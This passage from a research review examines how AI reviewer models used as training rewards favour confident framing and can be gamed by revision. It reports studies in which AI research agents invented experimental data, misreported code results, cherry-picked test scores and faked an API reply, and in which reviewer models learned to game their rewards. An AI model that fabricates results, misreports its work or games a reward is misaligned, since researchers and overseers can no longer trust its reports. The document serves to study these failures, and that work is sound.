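The researchers conclude that strict instructions didn't consistently change the models' sensitivity to rewriting. But one of the measures behind this conclusion averages the stronger and weaker versions together, so gains and losses largely cancel. The gap between those versions grew under strict instructions, from 0.46 to 0.72 for evidence and from 0.47 to 0.61 for novelty. Perhaps a reviewer model that checks more closely for evidence also gives more weight to sentences emphasizing it.

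The 1.36 points cancel out within a preference pair, but the gap can change the label.

### Reviewers that defer to confident authors

Sycophancy usually means a model agrees with a user to please them. In simulated peer review, a reviewer model can be sycophantic toward an author who sounds confident in the work. A policy can also become sycophantic toward the reviewer model by learning to write whatever the reviewer model scores highly.

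*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested how reviewer models respond to confident and cautious writing, using 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a cautious version of each paper, and six reviewer models scored them. The last column of the table shows how much each model's scores varied when it reviewed the same unchanged paper ten times.

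| Reviewer model | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Tie | Standard deviation of repeated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 1.24 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 39% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% | 0.49 |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 0.85 |

All six models favored the confident version. Gemini's preference looks weakest partly because its scores are so noisy that chance decides many of the comparisons. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 21.0% of the papers, and done the reverse for 2.8%. Its scores also agreed best with human reviewers' scores, so good agreement on ordinary papers does not rule out a preference for confident wording.

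Macharla Vasu and colleagues also tried wording typical of native and non-native writers of English, without adding grammatical errors. The choice of wording made little difference. To check that the test could detect a bias, they told some reviewer models to give substantial weight to linguistic style, and those models clearly favored the native-sounding versions.

#### A penalty for caution

Confident versions outscore cautious ones mostly because caution lowers the score. The cautious versions scored significantly below the original papers with all six models, while the confident ones scored significantly above them with only two. Adding hedges to a confident version lowered its scores with all three models tested, but removing words such as "clearly" had a significant effect with only one.

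The cautious versions, however, contained 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. Ordinary drafts would rarely differ that much.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, found a similar pattern with 100 ICLR 2025 papers and two reviewer models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1. Cautious phrasing of the main claims lowered scores by 0.39 points on average, and neutral phrasing made no significant difference. The paper's results also show small but statistically significant drops of 0.10 and 0.24 for bold phrasing, though the text describes those scores as nearly the same as the originals'.

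This seems to conflict with Baumann and colleagues' rewrites, which added hedging words and still scored higher. Those rewrites also changed many other things, so the scores may have risen despite the hedging.

Penalizing hedging may be reasonable when a reviewer model scores human papers. Human authors know things about their experiments that they leave out of the paper, and an author who writes "may improve" might have seen the method fail. Hedging could therefore indicate weaker evidence. But it stops being informative once a policy trains on the scores, because the policy can delete every "may" without running another experiment.

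*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that a reviewer model gave lower scores to human-written papers with more negative words in their abstracts. Those words were often there because the paper dealt with risks, bias or limitations. This is only a correlation, and the papers may have differed in other ways.

#### Prestige and rebuttals

Wang and colleagues also tested how information from outside the manuscript affects the score. Telling the reviewer model that a paper came from a world-leading laboratory raised its score by 0.25 points on average, while saying it came from a lesser-known institution lowered the score by 0.72. They describe the penalty as more than four times as large as the bonus, but that is true only for Gemini 2.5. Averaged over both models, it is about three times as large.

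Prestige should matter little in a training loop, since every draft comes from the same policy.

In the rebuttal test, each reviewer model received a confident reply to its criticisms, with no new evidence. Scores rose by 0.53 points on average. No paper's score fell, and 81% rose according to the text, or 89% according to a figure caption. Human reviewers at ICLR 2025 also raised their scores after rebuttals, by 0.37 points on average, but many of those rebuttals presumably contained new experiments or real clarifications. Wang and colleagues didn't test a rebuttal with good evidence, so we can't tell from their result whether the models would have rewarded it more than an empty one.

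CycleReviewer does not include such a discussion. Adding one for realism would give the policy a new way to raise its score without improving the paper.

### Papers in a language model's own style

*LLM-REVal* went beyond rewriting and compared papers by people with papers by a language model. Li, Gu and colleagues had DeepSeek models write a new paper from the keywords of each of 100 human-written ICLR submissions. The system made up its experimental results instead of running experiments, as in CycleResearcher's training. DeepSeek-R1 then simulated a conference's review of all 200 papers, including three reviewers, author rebuttals and a meta-review.

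The simulated conference accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human ones. The average scores differed by only 0.27 points (6.21 and 5.94), but the acceptance threshold of 6 lay between them, so this small difference in scores led to a large difference in acceptance rates. Reviewer models from three other developers showed the same general pattern.

Human judges disagreed with the reviewer model. Li, Gu and colleagues showed annotators the 15 pairs in which the model scored the machine-written paper furthest above the human one. The annotators chose the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the machine-written one in 33.3%. These pairs should have been the easiest for the model to get right, although choosing the largest leads also picks out its largest errors. Fifteen pairs are too few to show that people prefer the human papers in general, but the annotators' choices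 show no sign of the large advantage that the model gave the machine-written papers.

The two groups of papers also differed in their ideas and results, so style isn't the only possible explanation. Li, Gu and colleagues therefore had a model polish human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. Polishing 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94. It also made the papers more like machine-written ones on most statistical measures; for example, their vocabulary became more varied.

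### Policies that learn to please the reviewer

Hatzel and colleagues ran the closest test to a training loop in which no model's parameters change. One model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed each of 984 ARR submissions and then edited it in response to the review. It repeated this ten times. The researchers compared three sets of editing instructions with simply scoring the unedited paper again:

| Editing instructions | Higher score after ten rounds | Lower score |
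|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 22% |
| General improvement | 31% | 25% |
| Anything, including invented evidence | 36% | 28% |

After cosmetic edits, 36% of the papers gained points, but more than a quarter gained points without any edits. The edits therefore raised the share of papers that gained by only nine percentage points, and they lowered the share that lost points by six. The effect was statistically significant but small, and it was larger for rejected papers than for accepted ones.

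Surprisingly, rewrites that were allowed to invent evidence did no better than cosmetic edits. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that safety training discouraged the model from outright fabrication. The model mostly expanded the description of the methods, which may have made the papers inconsistent. This result is only slightly reassuring about a trained policy, since CycleResearcher had already learned to make up complete results.

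#### Keeping only the drafts that score better

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) found much larger gains from a similar process. They revised more than 500 recent preprints, leaving all figures, tables, equations and numerical results unchanged. Their system used several AI reviews of each paper to revise its presentation, and kept a new version only if it scored higher than the best so far. After at most eight rounds, scores had risen by 1.21 points on average, and 75.1% of papers had gained at least one point.

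They also compared their system with simpler methods on a smaller set of papers. These are the average gains with two of the reviewer models:

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the full paper | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Repeated rewrites of the abstract only | +0.46 | +0.27 |
| Repeated general revision of the full paper | +0.90 | +0.55 |
| Repeated revision aimed at a higher score | +1.53 | +1.02 |

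Hatzel and colleagues' editor carried each new draft forward whether or not it scored better. Yang and colleagues' system discarded drafts that failed to improve the score, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Some of that system's gain may also be luck, as it may be whenever the best-scored draft is selected. A SimPO loop also selects by score, and does so over thousands of papers.

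Feedback without selection seems to do very little. Li, Wang and colleagues had a model combine all six kinds of stronger framing in one rewrite. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the rewriter, this raised scores by 0.29 points under standard instructions. A second pass brought the gain to 0.41, and a third added little more. Giving the rewriter a review before the second pass didn't help. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, the combined rewrite had almost no effect (+0.02). GPT-5.5 also didn't raise its own scores when it reviewed a paper, revised it in response and scored the result.

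The gains therefore depend on which model writes and which one reviews, and Li, Wang and colleagues warn that repeated rewriting may make the two models more compatible without improving the assessment of the science. But the gains aren't always specific to one pair. Yang and colleagues found that revisions tuned to one reviewer model also raised the scores another model gave, which is one more reason not to rely on a second model as the held-out reviewer.

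#### Praise outweighs unsolved problems

Yang and colleagues had a separate model compare the reviews before and after each revision. The reviewer models described the paper's strengths more favorably in 86.1% of rounds. Their criticism became milder in 68.4% of rounds and harsher in 31.6%. It also became harsher in 15.8% of the rounds in which the overall score rose. A reviewer model can therefore criticize a paper more harshly and still raise its score because it has found more to praise.

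In one case, a paper tested on two datasets went from a 3 to a 6 after revisions that added no new experiments. The first review listed six weaknesses. In the review after the revisions, three were gone and the other three were milder, and the reviewer model repeated the paper's own description of its two datasets as a strength.

If a paper's main weakness was a concrete gap in its experiments, rewriting usually stopped raising its score between 5.0 and 5.5. The reviewer models were therefore still responding to substance to some extent. But this limit would not constrain a policy that invents its results.

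### When clearer writing is a real improvement

A defender of reviewer models could say that these experiments prove less than they seem to. Conferences have good reasons to score presentation, so a paper deserves a higher score if a rewrite makes it easier to follow.

The best evidence for this view comes from *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its system revised ICLR and NeurIPS papers to raise their scores on a rubric chosen to predict citations. The system could not edit tables and was instructed not to change experimental results. Judges with machine learning experience, who had or were pursuing doctorates, then compared the original and revised versions without knowing which was which. At least two of the three judges preferred the revision for 287 of 364 papers (79%), and about 74% of individual votes went to the revision. All three judges preferred the original for only 12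 papers.

*LLM-REVal* found a similar effect on a smaller scale. Human annotators checked whether revisions addressed the problems AI reviewers had raised, and they saw some improvement in 81 (47%) of the 174 problems that editing could fix. So revising a paper to satisfy a model can also make it better in people's judgment, even without new experiments.

The judges chose the better version but didn't rate how much better it was, so their votes can't show whether a rewrite that gained a full point deserved only a tenth of a point for clarity. The rise in APRES's own scores doesn't help to settle this either. With OpenAI's o3 as the model, papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected gained 2.98 points on the rubric, almost as much as the 3.33 gained by borderline papers. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the clear rejections gained more than the borderline papers did. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge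 that they can't guarantee the revisions preserved the scientific content.

Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make papers more readable, but they argue that an automatic rewrite serves the reviewer model's preferences, that no author checks it, and that papers grow more alike even if each one becomes clearer. The last point holds up best because it doesn't require the individual rewrites to be bad.

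Several of the results above are also hard to explain by clarity alone. If clarity were the cause, simpler language should have raised the scores, but it had almost no effect. Presentation scores should also have moved with overall scores, but the link was weak for most reviewer models. Macharla Vasu and colleagues likewise found that the confident versions received more praise for their presentation, but the size of that increase was almost unrelated to the change in score (a correlation of 0.04). Most likely, a typical rewrite makes a paper somewhat clearer but raises its score by more than the added clarity justifies.

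#### Tests that would separate clarity from gaming

The most direct test is to have human reviewers score both versions on the conference scale, with different people reading each one. If the model's score rises by 0.45 points and the average human score rises by 0.10, the other 0.35 points are inflation. Hatzel and colleagues call for a study of this kind. The noise estimated earlier for single ICLR 2024 reviews implies that the difference between two reviews of equally good versions has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. With one review of each version, 160 papers would reduce the standard error to about 0.15, small enough to distinguish a gain of 0.45 from no gain. The study would need 320 reviews, about one for every 240 that ICLR 2026 collected.

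Human scores wouldn't catch framing that misleads both people and models. To detect it, researchers could ask readers factual questions about the study, such as which datasets the method failed on. Readers of the rewrite should answer more of these correctly than readers of the original if it is clearer, but if it is only more flattering, they would make more mistakes, mostly in the authors' favor.

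A third test could rewrite papers with a known flaw. Clear writing should make the flaw easier to find, or at least no harder, so if a reviewer model catches it less often after the rewrite, the rewrite has obscured it.

### Small effects among three similar drafts

Half a point can decide the order of drafts written from the same references, though it is small compared with the differences between conference papers. The following example uses the earlier model, in which a score is quality plus style plus noise. If half the drafts use strong evidence framing and half use weak, the 0.59-point gap between them gives style a standard deviation of about 0.3. The noise of a single review is about 0.5 for the steadier models in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' study. The example assumes that real quality has a standard deviation of 1 point across a conference but only 0.2 among three drafts of one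 paper.

| What the reviewer model ranks | Top-scored beats bottom-scored on quality | Top-scored has the more favored framing |
|---|---|---|
| Three conference papers, one review each | 93% | 62% |
| Three drafts, one review each | 66% | 74% |
| Three drafts, average of four reviews | 72% | 83% |
| Three drafts, unlimited reviews | 77% | 91% |

Every row uses the same reviewer model. It appears to judge conference papers very well, and framing barely affects how it ranks them. Among drafts, framing is a better predictor than quality of which draft wins. Averaging several reviews reduces the noise that had been hiding both the model's accuracy and its preference for framing, so the labels become more accurate, but the preference for framing becomes even more consistent.

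In a CycleResearcher round with 1,384 pairs, a single review per draft would rank the more favorably framed draft higher in about 1,020 of them. Training on those rankings would teach the model to frame its drafts favorably, something it can do easily because rewording an abstract takes much less skill than designing a better experiment.

These numbers depend on how much the drafts vary. The 0.3 comes from deliberate rewrites in opposite directions, and a policy sampling at a low temperature probably produces milder differences. With half as much variation in framing, quality would matter slightly more than framing, at 67% against 63% for single reviews. But 0.2 points of variation in quality is a high estimate for drafts whose results are all invented.

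One possible remedy is to have a separate model rewrite all three drafts in the same neutral style before the reviewer model scores them. Wang and colleagues' neutral rewrites left average scores almost unchanged, so this probably wouldn't shift scores much overall. But it wouldn't help when a draft leaves out a failed dataset, because a neutral rewrite can't restore the missing result.

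## Audits of AI-generated papers: what the manuscript does not show

CycleResearcher invented its experimental results during training, so they did not have to be true. Weng and colleagues disclose this and add in a footnote that it applies to all the experimental results CycleResearcher generated for the study, which would include those in the papers that human experts read.

Suppose two drafts propose the same method, and each includes a results table with no experiment behind it. The first table shows the method beating three baselines by half a point and losing to a fourth. The second shows it beating all four by two points. A reviewer model can judge these results only by how they look, so it probably scores the second draft higher, and the policy learns to write tables like that.

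A policy therefore earns the same reward for a plausible table as for a true one, and reporting real results may even be a disadvantage. Real experiments crash, give mixed results, and sometimes show that the new component makes things worse. A policy that invents its results can make them fit whatever pattern accepted papers usually have.

Human experts rated CycleResearcher's papers higher for soundness than AI Scientist's, although CycleResearcher had invented its results and AI Scientist had run its experiments. Better writing and best-of-100 selection could explain the gap, but the invented results evidently did not lower the scores much.

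### Papers that misreport their own experiments

An AI system can run experiments and still report them incorrectly. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the first version of AI Scientist on reducing the energy use of recommendation algorithms. The system worked on twelve ideas, two of which the researchers had supplied. Five experiments failed because of coding errors. AI Scientist wrote papers about the other seven, and four of those papers contained incorrect or invented numbers.

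One experiment concerned e-fold cross-validation, which saves energy by testing a model on fewer splits of the data than the standard method. The system planned to try two, three, four and five splits, but its code used two every time. It also never re-ran the standard method for comparison. The results still showed e-fold cross-validation performing better, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because the method can save energy but not improve performance. An expert might have found that result suspicious, but would have needed the code to find the cause.

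AI Scientist's built-in reviewer model recommended rejecting all seven AI-written papers, but it also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four that conferences had accepted. Its criticism that the AI-written papers used a single small dataset was fair, but it did not flag their flawed results or missing sections. Such a reviewer would be of little use for preference pairs, because the dataset criticism applies equally to every draft.

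The sample is tiny and covers one dataset, one code template and one model, GPT-4o, from 2024. The failure rates are out of date because the system has since improved, and one of its papers passed the first round of review for a conference workshop, according to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*.

The mismatch between text and code seems to have lasted longer. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the second version of AI Scientist described using MadGraph and Pythia, two standard particle-physics simulators, when its code had actually fitted a simple formula to labels it generated itself. *ScientistOne* (2026) compared reported scores with re-run code and confirmed seven errors by the same system, including cherry-picking across stages of the search. In two others, the program had tuned its settings during the search but skipped the tuning when the auditors re-ran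 it, so the published number didn't match. Both papers present competing systems, so there is an incentive to find such faults, but anyone with the code can check them.

### An audit with and without the logs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, looked for faults that a paper can hide completely. They gave two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of AI Scientist, the artificial research task of building a classifier that accepts or rejects sequences of colored shapes according to a hidden rule. Because they controlled the data, they could tell when a reported score was implausibly high.

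In one test, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so no classifier could legitimately score above about 80% or 70%. An earlier preprint of the study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), lists each run, and AI Scientist reported 100% accuracy in three of its twenty. They found no sign that it had looked at the test answers. It had often used only part of the data or made up new data, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. A reader would have seen a method that beat the best known result by 20 or 30 points.

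Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which experiment to report. Each system's automated evaluator has access to the test results when it compares candidate experiments. They took sets of five candidates and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. AI Scientist chose that candidate in 49% of trials, compared with none before the reversal. Agent Laboratory did so in 10%, up from 1%.

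Selective reporting of this kind can mislead even when every reported number is accurate. Suppose five variants of a useless method differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the best of the five will look about 1.2 points better than it is. If the paper reports only that variant, its conclusion that the method helps will be wrong.

#### How much the logs add

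Luo and colleagues then had a language model audit a balanced set of flawed and clean projects. The model received a description of the fault to look for, and either the paper alone or the paper with the complete logs and code. It was right 53.7% of the time with the paper alone, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time with the logs and code. The reported F1 scores (0.42 and 0.81) imply that it caught roughly a third of the flawed projects from the paper alone and almost four-fifths with the logs and code. They also imply that it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the clean projects from the paper alone and a sixth with the logs and code.

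Some of this difference comes from how the researchers built the test. Certain faults hardly ever occurred on their own, so they planted them. To plant data leakage, for example, they changed the code so that the system trained on test data, and edited the logs to match. If the paper stayed the same, no auditor could have found the fault there. The preprint, which used an earlier version of the test with lower overall accuracy, gives results for each fault:

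| Fault | Origin | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on test data | Planted | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | Planted | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Choosing convenient benchmarks | Natural | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Reporting the best test result | Natural | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Access to the logs and code raised accuracy by 25 to 35 percentage points for planted faults but only 15 to 17 for natural ones. The basic finding holds for both, since accuracy from the paper alone stayed close to 50%. But the headline gain of 28 points is probably larger than an auditor would get with natural faults.

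The study covers two systems and one artificial task. The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also had an easier job than a real reviewer, who wouldn't know which fault to look for. A stronger model might find more clues in the text, but it couldn't recover the four discarded variants from a paper that never mentions them.

### When the honest answer is to stop

Sometimes a study cannot be done, and the correct output is a report that explains why. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) contains 33 research tasks built around such situations, for example a data file with column names and no data. Seven language models attempted every task, for 231 runs in total. The researchers judged that 36 runs (15.6%) involved outright misconduct. About 43 more were unreliable in other ways, which brings the total to 34.2%.

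In one task, Claude 4.6 Sonnet received an empty file of sensor readings. It reported loading 2,400 rows, described the condition of four machines that didn't exist, and issued a maintenance schedule for them. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to estimate the effect of advertising on sales. Each store's advertising budget depended on its earlier sales, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Gemini noted a possible remedy in a code comment, dropped it, and reported a return of about 1,099%. A reward based only on the report can't account for this comment, which is in the execution record.

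Yang and colleagues designed every task to tempt the model, so the 34.2% is not an estimate of how often AI systems misbehave in ordinary research. In the prompt, they also forbade it to stop or report failure, though doing so was the only correct response. They graded the runs themselves and didn't measure how well their judgments agreed.

They did test the effect of the prompt, using the three tasks with missing data. Each model attempted each task three times with the pressure to finish and three times without it:

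| Outcome | With pressure | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the report with synthetic data | 36 of 63 | 35 of 63 |
| Hid that the data were synthetic | 13 of 63 | 2 of 63 |

Removing the pressure made the models far more honest about what they had done, but no less likely to do it. (The abstract describes all seven models as inventing data across these tasks, which is hard to square with 36 runs out of 63.)

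A text-only reward could apply the same pressure through training. A draft that states its data file was empty has no results, so a reviewer model would presumably score it far below a complete paper. If the policy writes one honest draft and one with invented data, the honest draft becomes the rejected example in the preference pair.

### What careful reading can catch

Many faults show up in the text, and good reviewer models now find a large share of them. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Imitation* by inserting 1,164 logical contradictions into 257 published machine learning papers. A language model first mapped how each paper's evidence, methods and minor claims connect to its main claims. The researchers then made several copies of each paper and altered one passage in each copy. Some alterations contradicted a main claim directly, and others affected details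 several steps away.

The study's own reviewer system reads a paper in three passes, taking notes before it writes the review. It caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the best of three older systems. Part of the improvement came from using a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. All the systems caught fewer contradictions in minor details than in main claims.

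The system was much worse at finding real errors. In papers that their authors had withdrawn from a preprint site, it identified the stated error 16% of the time, or 26% if a similar concern counted. Most of those papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, so the comparison with inserted contradictions isn't quite fair. But the inserted contradictions were probably also too easy to catch, since human raters found that 34% of a sample didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. A contradiction counted as caught if any one of four reviews mentioned it, which is a more generous test than a single score used as a reward.

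#### Imitating reviewers and checking papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors included wrong signs in equations, inconsistent numbers and misrepresented citations. These are some of the detection rates on the machine learning papers:

| Reviewer model | One-sentence prompt | Detailed instructions |
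|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 51% |

OpenReviewer-8B, a small open model fine-tuned on about 79,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, caught three of the 180 errors in those papers. Learning to write and score like a reviewer evidently doesn't teach a small model to check a paper. This is worrying for CycleResearcher, because CycleReviewer also learned from conference reviews. CycleReviewer is about fifteen times larger and might do better, but nobody has tested it on these errors.

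False alarms would also matter if the score became a reward. Most of the stronger systems raised few overall, but 67% of their complaints about mathematics in unaltered machine learning papers were wrong. A policy trained on those complaints could learn to avoid correct equations that look unusual.

Zubeldia and colleagues didn't test whether reviewers notice missing controls or inadequate experiments. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) suggests that omissions are harder to catch than errors. Its author first planted errors in ten psychology papers, but current models caught them so easily that the test was useless. To make it hard enough, the author had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. A reviewer can notice that something is missing only by knowing that it belongs in the paper.

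### Which faults a text-only reward could penalize

When a reviewer model notices a fault, this helps training only if the model also lowers the score. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe an experiment with fabricated papers in which the score sometimes stayed high enough for acceptance even though the reviewer had noticed a fault. A developer could check for this problem before training by having the model score pairs of documents that differ only in one known flaw. *Tampered ML* (2026) builds such pairs from experiment proposals.

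With a reviewer model that passed such a test, the limits would depend on the fault:

| Fault | Could a text-only reward penalize it? |
|---|---|
| The abstract contradicts the results | Yes |
| Numbers in the text and tables disagree | Yes |
| An expected baseline is missing | Yes, if the reviewer model knows the field |
| A reference doesn't exist | Only reliably if the reviewer model can look it up |
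| The code does something other than what the paper describes | No |
| Nobody collected the data | No, if the numbers are plausible and consistent |
| The paper leaves out failed runs or unfavorable datasets | No, unless the text hints at them |

Penalizing visible faults would help a policy that runs real experiments. But a policy that invents its results can remove a contradiction by changing one made-up number to match another. Since invented data are easier to keep consistent than real data, a stricter reviewer model could train such a policy to fabricate results that are harder to detect.

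Giving the reward model access to logs would expose more of these faults, but only if the policy can't write the logs. In one SciIntegrity-Bench task, Qwen3.5 had to call an outside service but had no access key. It wrote a fake reply, with a message ID and usage statistics, and analyzed that. A trustworthy record has to come from the software that runs the experiment, which is one reason to base part of the reward on executed code.

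## Training reviewers to give a better reward

CycleReviewer learned to review by imitating published conference reviews. Since 2025, several groups have gone beyond imitation and trained reviewer models by reinforcement learning, with a separate reward that scores their reviews. A reviewer model can game this reward just as a writing policy can game a reviewer, so the reward's criteria for a good review matter a good deal.

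### Matching human scores

Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, stayed closest to imitation. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reviews with written reasoning, then trained it with three rewards:

- Rating consistency is exp(−(s − ŝ)²/2σ²), where s is the average human score and ŝ is the model's. It equals 1 for an exact match and falls toward 0 as the two move apart.
- The format reward subtracts points for missing parts of the review.
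- The judge's preference is 1 if a second language model prefers the new review to a reference review, and 0 otherwise.

Without the judge, the first two rewards produced generic reviews, which another language model rated no better than those from before reinforcement learning. This makes sense, since a model can attach the right score to almost any text. When Zeng and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning, the model gave nearly every paper a score of around 6, which would make it useless for preference pairs.

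On 472 ICLR 2025 papers, reinforcement learning raised the rank correlation between the reviewer model's scores and human scores from 0.335 to 0.634. The researchers chose papers spread evenly across the range of scores, so the figure would probably be lower for ordinary submissions. The model improved much less on a stricter measure, putting two papers in the same order as the human reviewers 57.9% of the time, up from 52.8%. This measure counts a tie as a mistake unless the human scores also tie, so frequent ties may explain much of the difference between the two improvements.

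### Rewarding the features of a good review

A reward can also measure features of the review instead of using the paper's score. *REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025) uses a classifier to identify sentences that contain elements such as criticism, praise, suggestions and examples. Its reward adds up the share of sentences containing each element, plus a measure of how much the review's wording overlaps with the manuscript's.

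Taechoyotin and Acuna trained one version of their reviewer model with equal weights on each part of the reward and another with weights fitted to people's votes between pairs of reviews. Out of a total weight of 9, the fit gave 8.67 to word overlap and 0.01 to criticism. The model trained with the fitted weights wrote long, redundant reviews, and Taechoyotin and Acuna judged the equal-weight version better. Word overlap may have accompanied reviews that people liked for other reasons, and it stopped being a good sign of quality once a model could raise its reward by repeating the manuscript. The fit also used only about 130 votes and did not predict them very well.

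The equal-weight version earned more than twice the reward of human reviews, but it had trained on that reward, and no human evaluated the result.

#### Less criticism during training

*REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026), the same researchers' next system, gives the reviewer model descriptions of the submitted paper's figures and an assessment of its novelty, both prepared by other models. It adds two rewards for agreeing with this material. The figure reward is the share of the review's sentences mentioning figures that are consistent with the descriptions, and the novelty reward is the share of those mentioning novelty that are consistent with the assessment. A review with only one sentence on novelty, copied from the assessment, therefore gets the full novelty reward.

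Criticism was the only part of the reward that fell during training. It tended to fall as praise and agreement with the novelty assessment rose, and Taechoyotin and Acuna conclude that training traded some criticism for higher scores on other parts of the reward. Their curves are standardized, so they do not show how large the drop was. Even so, a drop in criticism is bad for a model that a writing loop would use mainly to find faults.

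The benefit of the two added rewards is also uncertain. Agreement with the figure descriptions was 0.60 with both rewards and 0.54 with neither, but agreement with the novelty assessment was slightly lower with both (0.56) than with neither (0.58). The paper's text nevertheless reports that each reward achieved its aim.

#### Search counts and citations

In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) wanted rewards that don't depend on a language model's opinion of quality. Their 30-billion-parameter reviewer model can search a local index of computer science papers. Its reward is based on the review's format, the number of searches, the citations, and how similar the review is to a human one, which a separate model scores.

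| Part of the reward | Before training | After 100 steps | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required sections and length (maximum 1.5) | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Number of searches (maximum 1) | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Citation formatting | −0.93 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Citations present in the search log | −0.82 | Still rising | 0.86 |
| Similarity to a human review | −2.36 | Still rising | −0.91 |

The format and search rewards reached their maximum within 100 steps. This doesn't prove that the model gamed them, since it did what they were designed to reward. But once every review gets full marks for its headings, those marks no longer distinguish good reviews from bad ones during training. Su and colleagues keep these rewards so that the model doesn't lose the behavior later.

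The search reward is also a poor measure of research. Searching for one or two rounds earns the full reward whether or not it turns up anything useful. GPT-5.2 scored −0.55 on this part because it searched too much, yet people preferred its reviews to human ones in 90% of comparisons. They preferred the trained model's reviews in 85% of comparisons, up from 80% before training. All the reported percentages are multiples of five, which would fit 20 comparisons per model, and in that case the improvement from training amounts to one comparison.

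For the citation reward, software looks up each of a review's references in the log of what the search tool returned and penalizes the whole review if any is missing. Assuming a review scores 1 when all its references are in the log and −1 otherwise, the share of reviews with at least one missing reference fell from about 91% to 7%. The check does not test whether a cited paper supports the reviewer's point.

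Feature-based rewards can go wrong early. Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, trained models to score related-work sections and reviews against written criteria. In early runs, some models discussed only the criteria, and some kept writing until they reached the length limit. The researchers then penalized very short and very long outputs.

### Investigating the paper before judging it

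*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) changed how the reviewer model reads a paper. The model starts with only the title and table of contents. At each step it opens a section or searches for a passage, then updates a log of claims, open questions and notes. Suppose the introduction contains the claim that a method works across domains. The model records the claim as unverified, reads the experiments, finds that they cover only one domain, and marks the claim as weak. Every strength and weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log, and the software rejects any that don't.

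The training reward is fairly conventional. It penalizes invalid actions and rewards complete reviews, scores close to the human average, and high ratings from a language-model judge for technical depth and grounding in the paper.

Fang and colleagues tested four kinds of reviewer model on papers with planted logical errors, such as a result that contradicts the paper's conclusion. They built all four on the same 8-billion-parameter model and trained them on the same set of papers. The score errors below come from a separate set of 1,000 ICLR 2026 papers:

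| Training method | Average error in the score | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer | About 1.4 points | 2% |
| DeepReview, supervised training with written reasoning | About 1.4 points | 5% |
| ReviewRL, reimplemented | About 1.0 points | 17% |
| ProReviewer | About 1.1 points | 27% |

ReviewRL predicted scores slightly better than ProReviewer but found far fewer errors. Accuracy at predicting human scores is therefore weak evidence that a model has checked the paper. The reimplemented ReviewRL used the same training stages and rewards as ProReviewer, so the difference most likely comes from ProReviewer's reading procedure. The first row covers a small retrained version of CycleReviewer, not the original.

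Two people also audited 120 of ProReviewer's criticisms and praises. The cited log entries supported 98.3% of them, and 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper. The most common mistakes included reading a number from the wrong row or column of a table.

ProReviewer still missed almost three-quarters of the planted errors. In some cases the log contained the error but the final review left it out, so a score based only on the final review would miss it too.

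### PaperCritic and the reward for correct criticisms

The methods so far reward a review as a whole. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead judges each criticism separately, using two definitions developed from a study with seven AI researchers. A criticism is sound if its premises are correct according to the paper or knowledge of the field. It is substantive if it raises a moderate to significant concern that a main claim, or its central evidence, may not hold.

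#### Labels for 23,215 criticisms

Ryu and colleagues collected 23,215 criticisms of 989 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2023. Human reviewers wrote 62% of them and GPT-5.2 wrote the rest. GPT-5.4 then labeled every one:

- 27% were both sound and substantive.
- 28% were sound but not substantive.
- 45% were not sound. This group includes 19% that GPT-5.4 could not decide about, so only 26% were clearly wrong.

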